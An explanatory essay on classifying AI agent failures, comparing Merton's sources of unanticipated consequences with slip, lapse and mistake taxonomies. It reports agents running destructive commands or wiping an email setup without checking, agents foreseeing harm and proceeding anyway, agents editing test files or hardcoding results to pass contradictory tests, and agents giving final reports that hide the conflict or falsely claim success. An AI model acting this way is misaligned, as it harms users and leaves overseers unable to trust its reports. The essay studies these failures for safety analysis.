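# Classifying AI agent failures: Merton's sources of unanticipated consequences compared with human-error taxonomies

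## What does it mean to classify an AI agent's failure?

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that works on a task by taking a series of actions with tools, such as searching files, running commands, filling in web forms or sending email. Agents sometimes get these tasks wrong, and a few have deleted databases that their users needed. Classifying a failure means assigning it to a category in a fixed scheme, so that people can study it with others of the same kind.

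Researchers have built several schemes specifically for classifying AI agents' failures, but two older schemes about people could also be used. In 1936, the sociologist Robert Merton listed reasons why people who act on purpose, with a choice between alternatives, bring about results they did not foresee. Between the 1970s and 1990, the psychologists Donald Norman and James Reason and the engineer Jens Rasmussen developed the human-error tradition, which sorts errors by where things went wrong between a person's intention and the finished action.

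### How an agent run works

The programmer Simon Willison defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model first reads an instruction, writes out some reasoning about what to do next, and produces a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and the values to run it with. The software around the model, which engineers call the harness or scaffold, runs the tool and adds the result to the text. The model reads the longer text, reasons again and makes another call, and the loop repeats until the model stops and reports to the user. This cycle of thought, action and observation goes back to a 2023 design called ReAct, and *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) describes it as still the dominant design.

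Suppose a small charity keeps 400 files in a shared folder. The office manager asks an agent to sort them by project, delete duplicates and leave alone whatever the auditors have asked for. The agent calls a tool to list the folder, reads the list and reasons that two spreadsheets, budget.xlsx and budget (1).xlsx, are likely duplicates. It calls another tool to compare them, reads the result, deletes one, moves the remaining files into subfolders and reports that the folder is tidy.

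Each turn of the loop can go wrong in its own way. The listing tool may return only the first 100 of 400 files, leaving the other 300 where they were. The model may misread a file name and put a grant application under the wrong project. A move may fail because a colleague has the file open, and the agent may still report it as done. Or the agent may delete a file that somebody needs. A conventional program often stops with an error message when it fails, but, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out, an agent can fail silently and continue to a wrong or unsafe result.

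The trace is the full record of one run. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* includes outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results in it. For the charity's folder, it would hold the manager's instruction, the list of files, every call with the file names in it, and every result. The reasoning trace is the part in which the model writes out its thinking before it acts. It can be very useful to an investigator because it may state a false assumption explicitly. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, want developers to keep it for investigations, but they also warn that the written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action. A trace also has gaps, and this one would not show which files the auditors wanted unless the agent had looked that up.

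The model also does not always work from the whole trace. Its context window is the text it can take into account at one time, and it can't use anything that drops out unless the harness has stored it elsewhere. *UniACE* (2026), a framework for testing agents, has a separate heading for runs in which the history exceeds this limit and part of it is lost. The manager's remark about the auditors comes at the beginning of the run, so it may be among the first text to drop out. An investigator who reads the trace afterwards sees the rule, but it may no longer have been in the model's context window when the model deleted the file.

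Text can also lose its effect while it is still in the context window. Albayaydh and colleagues report tests of web agents from 2025 in which success fell from 40–50% on short versions of a task to below 10% when the same task was placed inside a long history, even though the relevant information was still in the window. These figures are for 2025 models, but the distinction matters for classification. A rule that has dropped out of the window and a rule that is present but has no effect are different explanations for a failure, even though the agent's behaviour may look the same.

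### Error, failed task, harm and cause

Suppose the treasurer cannot find budget (1).xlsx the next morning. The file held the corrected figures, and the auditors had asked for it. Four things in this story are easy to confuse. The error is the wrong step, which was deleting a file that was not a duplicate. The failed task is the difference between the folder's current state and what the manager wanted. The harm is the effect on people, such as a fine because the charity sent the auditors the wrong budget. The cause is whatever explains the error, and nobody knows it yet.

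Computer engineers have long made similar distinctions. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues use "failure" for the event in which a system's service departs from correct service, and "error" for the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. They define a "fault" as the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error. That qualifier matters because an investigator can look up a deletion in the trace but has to infer its cause.

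They also note that many errors never lead to a failure. Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRx*, had annotators mark every misstep in failed runs from several systems. The annotators found 295 missteps in 44 runs of Magentic-One, where an orchestrating agent directs others that browse the web, open files and run code. Each run's label came from the earliest misstep from which the agent did not recover. In one case, an earlier dataset had attributed the failure to a step from which the orchestrator recovered by switching from the web agent to the file agent. The run became unrecoverable only later, after an invented file path. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) uses a somewhat different rule, which labels the first point where a run leaves the right path and treats the final error as only a symptom. The two rules can pick different steps in the same run, and so give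 it different labels.

Whether the task failed is a separate question, and it can't be answered from the agent's own report alone. In Anthropic's example, an agent ends by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The grader can also be wrong. Anthropic describes a test in which its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy and "failed" the test as written, though its solution was better for the user.

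Harm varies independently of both. If the charity has a backup, the treasurer restores the file in a minute and nobody is harmed. An agent can also cause harm by doing exactly what it was asked, as when it deletes a true duplicate and a colleague's presentation, which linked to that copy, breaks in front of a donor. The OECD, whose definition Ezell and colleagues adopt, defines an AI incident by harm to people, critical infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment, and uses "hazard" for an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. This definition suits a public register but is a poor guide to what went wrong in a run, because two identical deletions would be classified differently depending on whether somebody had made a backup.

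That leaves the cause. At least six different histories could end with the same missing spreadsheet.

| What happened before the deletion | What might prevent a repeat |
|---|---|
| The reasoning chose budget.xlsx for deletion, but the tool call named budget (1).xlsx | A check of each call against the stated plan |
| The rule about the auditors had dropped out of the context window | A copy of standing rules that the harness puts back before every deletion |
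| The model inferred from the names that the contents were the same, and compared nothing | A compulsory comparison |
| The comparison tool read only the first sheet and returned "identical" | A repair to the tool |
| The manager meant "same content" by duplicate, and the agent worked with "same name" | A question to the manager before the work starts |
| The reasoning mentioned the auditors' rule, and the agent deleted the file anyway to finish the job | No permission to delete without approval |

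Real runs show the same pattern. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) labelled each run by its symptom and by where the problem began. Each of the frequent symptom labels covered between 4 and 11 different origins. For example, "incorrect verification" included a checking step that approved an invented fact and one that correctly checked a solution to the wrong task, because an earlier handoff between agents had garbled the assignment. Ezell and colleagues cite two accidents with the same self-driving vehicle and similar injuries. One involved unexpected braking and the other a misread stop sign, a difference that is lost if a register records only "collision".

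### What a classification is for

People usually classify failures to prevent them from happening again. In *A Human Error Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents*, Wiegmann and Shappell (2001) observed that over forty years, accidents caused by mechanical failure alone had fallen markedly, while those involving human error had fallen much more slowly. They attributed this partly to poor records. Investigators entered mechanical faults into well-defined databases but human errors into vague ones, so nobody could see which errors recurred. When Wiegmann and Shappell reclassified 119 airline accidents using a scheme based on Reason's work, they found that errors in practised routines, such as skipping a checklist item, occurred in about 60% of them. This finding gives a training programme a target, though it doesn't show that the training will work.

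A shared scheme also lets people compare systems. Howard and Longstaff (1998), in *A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents*, complained that organisations could not combine their security records because each used its own terms. Common headings make it possible to see, in Barke and colleagues' data, that a third of the failed runs in a simulated shop failed because the user's request lacked necessary information, while none of the Magentic-One runs failed for that reason. Some of that difference surely lies in the tasks rather than the agents, so such comparisons need careful reading.

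Classifying a failure also affects who is held responsible. The toolmaker bears some responsibility if the charity's comparison tool was faulty, the harness's developer if the harness dropped the rule, and perhaps the manager if the instruction was unclear. A wrong label can therefore blame the wrong party. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* found an example in Who&When, a dataset that researchers use to test methods for assigning blame among agents. In 26 of its 58 hand-crafted runs, the model provider's content filter had rejected a request, the run had crashed, and the experiment script had printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The dataset still blames an agent for 25 of these failures, most often the one that browsed the web.

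### Five tests for a scheme

O'Connor (2008) notes in *HFACS with an additional level of granularity* that there is no standard method for judging a classification. Howard and Longstaff list six properties of a good one, including that its categories cover every case and do not overlap. Wiegmann and Shappell checked whether their scheme covered every cause, whether different users agreed, and whether the result revealed anything new. For agent failures, these concerns reduce to five tests.

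A classification scheme should first cover every failure. Wiegmann and Shappell's scheme had a place for all 319 human causes that official investigators had recorded in the accidents they studied. Agent failures complicate this because part of the trouble lies outside the model. A scheme with headings only for an agent's conduct has no place for the crash in the Who&When runs, whereas Barke and colleagues have separate headings for system failures and for runs that safety filters block. Full coverage is easy to achieve, though, because any scheme can add a heading called "other".

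So a scheme also needs separation, meaning that its categories keep different failures apart. Howard and Longstaff criticise lists that have separate entries for "virus" and "logic bomb", since a virus may contain a logic bomb. They also criticise schemes that sort every attack into corruption, leakage or denial of service. Most attacks fit neatly into one of the three, but the reader learns very little from the category. For the charity, a heading such as "wrong file deleted" would have the same defect, because all six rows of the table would fall under it.

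Agreement measures whether two people who read the same trace choose the same label. Researchers usually report it as kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance. Clear definitions help, and Barke and colleagues add a list of yes-or-no questions for doubtful cases. Even when agreement is high, everyone may be wrong in the same way, as the Who&When labels suggest.

That is why we need a separate test of whether the available record can support the label. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that a reader of a finished transcript cannot tell a cause of the failure from something that merely occurred alongside it, and that an experiment is needed. In the charity's case, an engineer would restore the folder and the agent to the moment before the deletion, put the auditors' rule back into the text, change nothing else,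 and let the agent continue. The engineer would repeat this several times. If the spreadsheet survives with the rule but not without it, the missing rule is probably the cause.

Restoring a saved state exactly is difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools failed at random, and restored each from an apparently perfect copy. At the lower of two failure rates, 9 of the 24 continued differently from the original run, and at the higher rate 20 did, until the researchers also restored the position of the random number generator. Few investigators of a real accident will be able to do this. The rest can apply a more modest evidence test by considering how much they would have to guess to assign a label.

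The last test is whether the label suggests what to change. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) sorts 385 faults from open-source agent projects separately by type, symptom and root cause. Mismatched data formats accounted for 28% of the root causes, and changes in the outside software that a project relies on accounted for another 22%. An engineer can act on either of those causes, whereas "the agent behaved strangely" may describe a symptom accurately without suggesting what to fix.

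Improving a scheme on one of these tests can make it worse on another. Critics had found Wiegmann and Shappell's categories too coarse to suggest particular remedies, so the US Department of Defense adopted a version with 147 detailed codes. O'Connor asked 123 naval aviators who were training as safety officers to use it, each analysing one of two real accidents. They mostly agreed on which codes did not apply, but agreement was below an acceptable level for every code that at least half of them had picked as a cause. O'Connor recommended fewer codes with less overlap.

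## What are Merton's sources of unanticipated consequences, and what would each look like in an agent?

Merton published his list in 1936 in *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, an article in the *American Sociological Review*. He noted that almost every major social thinker had addressed the problem of unforeseen results, in fields from theology to technology, but they had used so many names for it that nobody had studied it systematically.

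### Purposive action and its results

Merton limits his subject to conduct, meaning action that has a motive and so involves a choice between alternatives. The actor doesn't need a clear purpose, and Merton thinks people's aims are usually hazy. The action doesn't need to be rational either, since someone who picks a poor means to an end is still acting purposively. Strictly speaking, he counts as a consequence only what would not have happened without the action, though he grants that in practice results come from the action and its circumstances together.

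An agent's run fits most of this. At each turn the model produces one of many possible tool calls, often after comparing options in its reasoning. It is less clear whether anything in the run counts as a motive.

An unforeseen result can also be welcome. For example, the agent at the charity with the 400 files might move the donor list into a subfolder and unexpectedly break an old public link that let anyone read the donors' addresses. For Merton, this is an unanticipated consequence just as the loss of the budget spreadsheet is. Registers of agent failures include only unwelcome results, so we can't tell from them how often the same habits, such as acting before every fact is in, turned out well.

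### Ignorance and chance

The most obvious reason people fail to foresee a result is that they don't know enough. Merton gives no detailed example of this and argues from the kind of knowledge people have about human affairs. That knowledge usually gives them only a range of possible results, with rough probabilities at best, because no two situations are alike enough for one to show exactly what will happen in the next. He adds that acting in partial ignorance is often sensible, because time and energy are limited and a person who tried to remove all uncertainty first would rarely get anything done.

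Within ignorance, Merton separates out chance consequences, which arise from circumstances too numerous and complex for anyone to have predicted the result. He suggests that these perhaps belong in a category of their own, because they reflect the limits of what anyone could find out, not just what the actor happened to know. Later readers have not settled the point. Mica (2015), in *The "Merton Classification" in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected*, refers to five sources but then names six, listing complexity separately.

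For an agent, the investigator could check whether the text the model had when it acted contained the fact that would have revealed the result. In an invented run, the charity's agent moves last year's invoices into a subfolder. At the end of the month, a program on the bookkeeper's computer looks for them in the old place and finds nothing. If no file or message mentioned that program, the agent was ignorant of it. A chance consequence would need something stranger. For example, a colleague's laptop might reconnect after a week offline at the moment of the move, and the synchronising software might resolve the conflict by restoring half the deleted duplicates under new names.

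Ignorance applies well to agents because a trace lists what the agent read during the run, and no comparable record exists for a human mind. But the trace doesn't list the general knowledge the model gained in training. If an agent breaks a spreadsheet by moving a file that the spreadsheet's formulas refer to, the lack of any explanation of spreadsheets in the run doesn't show that the agent was ignorant of how they work. A rule may also drop out of the context window halfway through a run, and Merton has no separate heading for something the actor once knew and lost.

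### Error

Merton thinks error may be as common as ignorance and can occur at any stage of an action. People can misjudge the present situation, predict wrongly from it, choose the wrong course, or carry out the right course badly. His main example is habit. A procedure that has worked many times becomes automatic, and the person stops noticing that it worked only under certain conditions. He also counts attending to only part of the situation as error, which ranges from simple neglect to an obsessive refusal to consider some element of the problem, or wishful thinking that distorts the facts.

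The question for a trace is then whether the agent had the facts it needed and, if so, at which stage it went wrong. Suppose, in another invented run, that the agent compares forty pairs of files whose names differ only by "(1)" and finds that the files in each pair are identical. It then stops comparing and deletes the forty-first copy based on its name alone, but that copy held different figures. This is very close to Merton's account of habit, except that the habit formed earlier in the run rather than over years of practice.

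The line between error and ignorance is less clear than the two questions suggest. *Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025) presents 90 tasks for agents that operate a desktop computer. One task asks the agent to run a script that tidies a directory containing two scripts. Agents often guessed from the names and ran one without reading it, which deleted all the files. This could be ignorance, because the agents didn't know what the script would do, or error, because opening it would have told them and Merton counts a failure to examine the situation as error. The right label depends on how much checking one could fairly expect before a command of that kind, which the investigator has to decide because the trace doesn't show it.

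Error also applies easily to agents, but partly because the category is so broad. It includes a misread date, a bad forecast and a mistyped file name, although the human-error tradition would classify the mistyped name separately.

### The imperious immediacy of interest

Merton's third source applies when actors care so much about the immediate result that they don't consider the act's other results. He borrows a deliberately fanciful example from the eighteenth-century philosopher Giambattista Vico, in which men carried their mates into caves to satisfy their desires out of God's sight and so founded the family. He also cites Adam Smith's investor, who seeks only his own profit and, as if led by an invisible hand, increases the wealth of the whole society. His third example is couples who limit births for economic reasons and thereby change how many siblings children grow up with and, in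 large numbers, how fast a population grows.

Merton finds it ironic that a strong interest in an outcome gives a person every reason to study the situation carefully, but also produces emotional bias that gets in the way. The resulting action can be rational for the immediate goal and irrational for the person's life as a whole, because it damages other things the person values.

An investigator could check whether the agent considered any result other than the one it was working towards. In an invented example, an office manager wants the shared folder under its storage limit by noon. The agent deletes the largest files first, which are the only recordings of the trustees' meetings. In its reasoning, it counts megabytes at every step but never considers what the files are.

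Shayegani and colleagues found this pattern in real runs and called it execution-first bias, a focus on how to do something over whether to do it. In one task, the agent is told to copy the contents of a text file into a comment on somebody's post. The file contains a death threat. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 repeated the threat in its reasoning and went straight on to where to click and which keyboard shortcuts to use. The threat was in the context window, so ignorance doesn't explain why the model didn't consider whether to post it.

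When the researchers told agents to pause before each step and reflect on the context, the share of tasks in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blindly pursued the goal fell from 63.3% to 21.1%. If a reminder is enough to make the model notice a consequence, the model could have foreseen it all along but didn't, which is what Merton describes. The average across nine models under ordinary instructions was 80.8%, but this is a poor estimate of how common immediacy is. The researchers had refined the tasks in pilot runs until they reliably produced the behaviour, the models date from 2024 and 2025, and the figure includes runs in which the agent noticed the problem.

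A second piece of evidence comes from *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), which includes cases in which agents behaved worse when the prompt merely rewarded a performance figure than when it ordered them to reach it. One explanation it offers is that an order tends to state the conflict with the rules openly, whereas an incentive can narrow the agent's focus to the figure until it fails to retrieve the relevant safety norms. This closely matches Merton's third source, immediacy of interest. The paper also suggests that the commanding tone may trigger the model's trained refusals, or that the agent may see the conflict and rationalize it away. Merton's third source does not apply in that last case, because the agent has considered a further consequence.

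The pattern of focusing on one result and neglecting the rest can apply to agents without Merton's explanation for it, emotional bias. An investigator can establish from a trace that the reasoning covered only storage space, without determining why.

### Basic values

Basic values resemble immediate interest, but Merton separates the two. Someone acting from a basic value ignores further consequences because the value seems to make the action necessary. Someone driven by an immediate interest wants the result, whereas someone acting from a basic value may be thinking only about doing their duty. Merton's example comes from Max Weber's study of Protestantism and capitalism. Ascetic believers worked hard and spent little because their faith required it, so they grew rich, and their wealth wore away their asceticism. Merton generalises from this that acting on a value can set off processes that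 change the value itself.

To apply this to an agent, we first have to say what its values are. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents with their own email accounts and file systems, uses "values" to mean the tendencies and constraints that come from the model provider's training and from the owner's instruction files and settings. It makes no claim about inner moral commitments, and likewise uses phrases such as "the agent believed" as shorthand for observable behaviour.

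With that definition, the investigator can check whether the agent's reasoning treats a rule or principle as sufficient ground for the action, regardless of the consequences. Suppose the charity's standing instructions forbid keeping personal data longer than necessary. The agent finds a list of past donors, reasons that the rule requires deleting it, and does so. The charity needed the list to reclaim tax on the donations.

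Merton's basic-values source is hard to apply to agents for two reasons. First, an agent's whole task comes to it as an instruction, so almost any action seems required by some instruction, and a trace rarely shows whether the agent wanted a result or was doing a duty. If the agent clears the folder because the manager asked for a clear folder, either label would fit. Second, an agent that appeals to duty has often noted the consequence that Merton's actor overlooks. Shayegani and colleagues asked agents to create a 20,000-gigabyte partition, a reserved section of a disk, on a 54-gigabyte disk. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4 described this in its reasoning as unsafe and unrealistic, then concluded that it should go ahead because the user had requested it. The researchers call this request-primacy. It resembles action from a basic value, but it falls outside Merton's definition because the agent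 had considered the consequence.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Merton treats the last source separately and calls it "peculiar to human conduct". People can read a published prediction about society and act differently, and the prediction may then fail. A forecast of the return of Halley's comet has no effect on the comet. Marx predicted that wealth would become concentrated and workers poorer. According to Merton, this prediction helped persuade workers to organise and bargain collectively, which slowed the process Marx had described.

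Unlike a comet, an agent can read a forecast of its own behaviour and change course because of it. The simplest counterpart would occur within a run. Suppose an office manager writes in the notes the agent consults each morning that the agent tends to delete files the auditors need, so the spreadsheets should be checked afterwards. The agent reads this and leaves every spreadsheet alone, including thirty true duplicates, so the prediction defeats itself. An investigator would ask whether a forecast of the agent's behaviour reached the model and whether the behaviour changed because of it. The investigator can check the first in the trace, but checking the second requires repeating the run without the line in the notes.

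A forecast can also reach a model through its training data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied what the training text contained about AI systems. They gave the models scenarios with two possible actions, one acceptable and one misaligned, such as deceiving the developers to avoid a shutdown. A model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. When about 1% of the training text consisted of extra documents about AI systems that misbehave, the figure rose to 51%. With extra documents about AI systems that behave well, it fell to 9%. On topics that the extra documents had not covered, the model trained on ordinary text and the one given documents about misbehavior both chose the misaligned action 40% of the time, while the one given documents about good behavior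 chose it 6% of the time.

This shows that descriptions of AI behaviour can change AI behaviour, at least in small models answering two-option questions. The models moved towards the description, as in what Merton later called a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which an initially false belief prompts behaviour that makes it true. The usual example is a run on a sound bank. But the corresponding source on Merton's 1936 list is the self-defeating prophecy, which *Model-based and empirical analyses of stochastic fluctuations in economy and finance* (2024) describes as the logical converse, a prediction that prevents what it predicts.

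Tice and colleagues gave all their models the same further training in safe and helpful conduct. Afterwards, the model that had been trained on extra documents about misbehaviour chose misaligned actions less often than the one trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that later training may more easily remove a tendency that is prominent early on. The result looks self-defeating at first, but this process is nothing like workers hearing a forecast and organising against it.

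Self-defeating prediction also fits agent failures poorly because it explains why somebody's prediction about the agent went wrong, while ignorance, error, immediacy and values explain why the agent's own action had results it did not foresee. In Merton's example, the failed expectation was that of Marx, the forecaster. In the charity's case, it was that of the manager, whose note did not have the intended effect. An investigator who wants to label the agent's failure will seldom have a use for this source.

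### Factors that occur together

Merton calls his sources factors and warns that none of them alone explains any concrete case. He meant them as influences to look for, not as mutually exclusive categories, so an analyst may find several in the same action.

Shapira and colleagues describe an example. A researcher asked Ash, a colleague's agent, to keep a fictional password secret and then to delete an email about it. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it looked for alternatives and described resetting the whole email account as a "nuclear" option. After the researcher approved, Ash checked again and then wiped its own local email set-up. Its owner had to reinstall the mail system, which had been very difficult to set up the first time. Ash reported that the secret had been deleted, but the email was still in the online mailbox.

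Ignorance fits if Ash had no information that a local reset would leave the online copy in place. Error fits too, since Ash overlooked easier remedies, such as asking the researcher to change the password. Ash seems to have pursued one deletion and neglected the owner's need for a working mailbox, which suggests immediacy. Ash had also agreed to keep the secret, so a value may have been involved. Shapira and colleagues compare the case to the frame problem, the old difficulty of getting a program to work out what else an action will change. They also describe a possible conflict between obeying the owner and keeping someone else's secret, but add that the case does not establish one. An investigator using a form that allows only one cause would have to discard evidence for the others.

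The list nevertheless became known as a classification. Mica reviewed later sociologists' responses to it and found that some accepted it, some extended it, some incorporated it into their own work, some changed its subject, and some dropped it for another author's scheme. Mica says that these sociologists, and Merton himself, rarely paid attention to one another's changes, so the improvements never accumulated. In a book on the same field, Mica says researchers have recently moved from asking about the sources of unintended consequences to asking what makes them possible.

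Merton's list therefore gives anyone classifying agent failures familiar headings but no agreed definitions. They must also decide whether to allow one label per failure or several. Allowing several is more faithful to Merton, but it makes counts harder to compare, because one investigator may record two factors in a failure where another records four.

### Whose purpose?

Merton takes the actor's purpose as given, though he warns that the real purpose can be hard to establish. He leaves the origin of motives to psychology and asks only why the result differed from what the actor expected. For an agent, the instructed task can stand in for the purpose, so nobody has to decide whether a language model wants anything. Merton also thought that formally organised action gave sociologists a better opportunity for study than the unorganised acts of individuals, because an organisation usually states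 its purpose and procedure explicitly, much as an agent's written instructions do.

But one run can contain several purposes. The office manager wanted a tidy folder with nothing important missing. The instruction mentioned sorting, duplicates and the auditors. The agent may have settled on removing every file with a repeated name. Deleting budget (1).xlsx would then have achieved the agent's purpose, with the loss of the figures inside it as the only unanticipated consequence, but the deletion itself would still have been a failure for the manager.

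In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave agents 20 small programming tasks, each with a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. In one task, the program must recognise palindromes while ignoring capitals and punctuation, but one test passes only if the program rejects "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". They told the agents to follow the specification, said that a task counted as accepted once all tests passed, and forbade changes to the test file. They counted it as cheating if an agent edited that file or made its program pass the contradictory test. Two Claude models never cheated in 240 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of its runs, and the Chinese models Qwen3.7-Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 69% and 65%.

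The researchers then added a short instruction that the specification takes priority, and that the agent should leave the contradicting test failing and report the conflict. They ran 280 more episodes with seven models, and no agent cheated. The original instructions had set two standards of success that no program could meet together, so in Merton's terms the purpose was not given. Some of the apparent disregard for the task was a choice between two readings of it. But ambiguity can't excuse the 27 original episodes in which Qwen and DeepSeek edited the test file, because the ban on doing so was clear.

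### Unintended and unanticipated

Merton's sources all explain why an actor failed to foresee something, so they don't explain why an actor would foresee a harm and go ahead anyway. The political scientist Frank de Zwart argued in 2015 that social scientists had largely stopped considering this second case because they had replaced Merton's word "unanticipated" with "unintended" and treated the two as synonyms. Merton himself added to the confusion. His 1936 article is strictly about what people did not foresee, but in *Social Theory and Social Structure*, one of the most cited books in sociology, he used both words for the same thing.

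Unanticipated consequences are always unintended, but an actor can anticipate a consequence without intending it. De Zwart's plainest example is a doctor who prescribes a drug, expects side effects and judges the cure worth them. He also discusses the shortage of girls under China's one-child policy, which researchers often describe as an unintended consequence. There is evidence that officials foresaw the shortage, kept the policy and suppressed discussion of the problem. Calling such a result only "unintended" suggests that nobody foresaw it and hides the decision to accept it.

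The same grid works for an agent. The runs in it are invented.

| | The agent foresaw the result | The agent did not foresee it |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | The duplicates are gone, as planned | Impossible |
| Not intended | The reasoning notes that a colleague will lose access to a file, and the agent moves it anyway | The bookkeeper's program can no longer find the invoices |

Only the bottom right cell fits Merton's account, but real agent failures also fall in the bottom left cell. In one of Shayegani and colleagues' tasks, a user makes the contradictory request to protect confidential files by giving everyone full access to them. In its reasoning, OpenAI's o4-mini described the setting as insecure and recommended a safer one, but ended with the command for the insecure one. Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, created such conflicts on purpose, for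 example with a rule against flights and a deadline that only a flight could meet. They argue that capable models under such pressure still understand the rule but change how they rank their goals, override the rule and construct a justification.

Jiang and Tang contrast this with reward hacking, in which a system raises its measured score without doing the job the score was meant to measure. They say the model is typically unaware that it is departing from what people expect. Ozer and Nti found evidence against this. They recorded 467 episodes of cheating, including those from two models they tested later. In 454 of them, both AI judges found that the agent had recognised the conflict between the test and the specification in its reasoning. In 161, the agent even described its own approach there as a hack, hardcoding or cheating. Written reasoning is imperfect evidence, but these traces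 show foresight as far as a trace can.

Classifying these episodes as ignorance or error would misdescribe them and point to the wrong remedy. More information about the test would not have helped an agent that had already identified the problem, but a clear order of priorities did. Loose wording also affects who is held responsible. *That's important, but* (2023), a study of how computer scientists anticipate the effects of their research, cites Parvin and Pollock's warning that imprecise talk of unintended consequences lets people disclaim responsibility for perfectly foreseeable effects. A company that calls its agent's deletion of a database an unintended consequence may be telling the truth while omitting that the danger appeared in the agent's reasoning before the command ran.

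With agents, more than one party's foresight also matters. In 159 of the 467 episodes, the agent recognised the conflict in its reasoning, but its final report either omitted it or misrepresented the program as following the specification. A user who relied on such a report would later be surprised by a conflict that the agent had written down before it acted.

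## What are slips, lapses and mistakes, and how do they relate to Merton's categories?

Merton's category of error covers both a bad forecast and a mistyped file name, which human-error researchers treat as very different failures. Someone who mistypes a name had a sound plan but did something else, while someone who forecasts badly may do exactly what they planned and still fail. Norman studied the first kind of failure, Rasmussen described how people control routine and unfamiliar work, and Reason combined the two lines of research in a scheme that Wiegmann and Shappell later adapted for aviation accidents.

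### Norman's action slips

*Categorization of Action Slips* (Norman, 1981) defines a slip as an action that was not what the person intended. Norman examined about 1,000 incidents, including 200 he had collected himself. For those 200, he tried to find out what the person had been thinking at the time. In one incident, a runner who was counting steps decided to say good morning to a woman ahead. She said it first, and the runner replied "Thirty-three" instead of "Good morning".

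Norman explains slips with schemas, units of memory that each control part of an action. The intention to drive home is a high-level schema that activates lower-level schemas for steering, braking and taking the usual turns. Each of these runs when it is active enough and the situation matches its trigger conditions closely enough. A very active schema can run even when the match is poor.

This is why a driver can talk to a passenger on the way home, but it also makes slips possible. To stop at the fish shop, Norman needs an extra schema for leaving his usual route at one turning. If that schema isn't active enough when he reaches the turning, he stays on the usual route and arrives home without fish.

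Norman sorts slips by where this process goes wrong. Some come from faulty activation, as when a strong habit captures the action or when someone walks to the bedroom and forgets why. Others come from faulty triggering, as when the runner said the next number instead of a greeting. A third group arises while the intention is forming and includes what Norman calls mode errors. He describes an experimental text editor with one mode for entering text and another for giving commands. A user who tried to insert the word "edit" while the editor was in command mode destroyed the whole manuscript and then the means of undoing the damage.

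Mode errors fit Norman's definition awkwardly, because the user types what they meant to type. Norman says that in such cases the person properly forms and carries out the intention but misclassifies the situation.

Norman deliberately left out errors in setting goals, making decisions and solving problems. Someone who drives as planned to a fish shop that closed last year has not made a slip, so his categories don't cover the error.

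### Rasmussen's three levels of control

Rasmussen came to the subject from engineering. He worked at a Danish atomic research laboratory, where he designed a reactor control room and studied how technicians find faults in electronic circuits, according to Surfing Complexity's *From Rasmussen to Moylan* (2026). His 1983 paper *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* distinguishes three ways people control what they do.

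At the skill level, a person forms an intention and then acts smoothly without conscious control, as in riding a bicycle. At the rule level, the person recognises a familiar situation and follows a stored rule, which may come from experience, instructions or earlier problem solving. The knowledge level, despite its name, applies when the person doesn't already know what to do. With no rule to follow, they have to set an explicit goal, think of possible plans and test them by trying them out or by reasoning about how the system works.

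Rasmussen illustrates the levels with a flow meter on a pipe. An operator who holds the needle at a set point with continuous small corrections is working at the skill level. If the valve is closed and the meter gives a particular wrong reading, the operator can follow a rule and recalibrate the meter. If the reading is still wrong after recalibration, the operator has to reason about possible causes, such as a leak. The operator uses the same meter in each case, so an investigator can't tell the level from the instrument alone.

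The levels also interact, and Rasmussen says the boundary between skill and rule is not quite distinct, because it depends on the person's training and attention. A rough test is whether people can explain what they are doing, since they can usually report the rules they follow but can't describe how they control a practised skill. That test relies on human self-report, so it may not work for a language model.

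People find it hard to move up to the knowledge level. Rasmussen quotes operators who testified to Congress about the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. One had interpreted a gauge according to the emergency procedure, which covered only the accidents the plant's designers had anticipated. Another said the crew were still trying to work out which procedure to follow, although nobody had written one for what was happening.

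### Reason's questions about intention

Reason became interested in error in the early 1970s, when his cat howled for food while he was making tea and he spooned cat food into the teapot. Darby (2014) retells the story in *Error Messages*, a review of Reason's book *A Life in Error*. Making tea and feeding the cat were both so habitual that Reason could do them while thinking about something else, and both involved spooning something into a container.

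In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of his 2008 book *The Human Contribution*, Reason sorts errors with three questions about intention:

1. Was there a prior intention to act? If not, the behaviour was involuntary and doesn't count as an error.
2. Did the actions go as planned? If not, the person made a slip or had a lapse. A slip is a failure to carry out the action correctly, and a lapse is a failure to remember it.
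3. Did the actions achieve what the person wanted? If not, the plan was probably inadequate, which makes the error a mistake.

These questions can work for an AI agent if we treat the plan in its reasoning as its intention. Suppose the agent at the charity with the 400 files has deleted budget (1).xlsx, which the auditors needed. If the agent chose to delete budget.xlsx in its reasoning but named the other file in the tool call, it made a slip. If it planned to check each file against the auditors' list but that step dropped out of its context window, it had a lapse. If it planned to delete budget (1).xlsx because it assumed that files with similar names have the same contents, it made a mistake.

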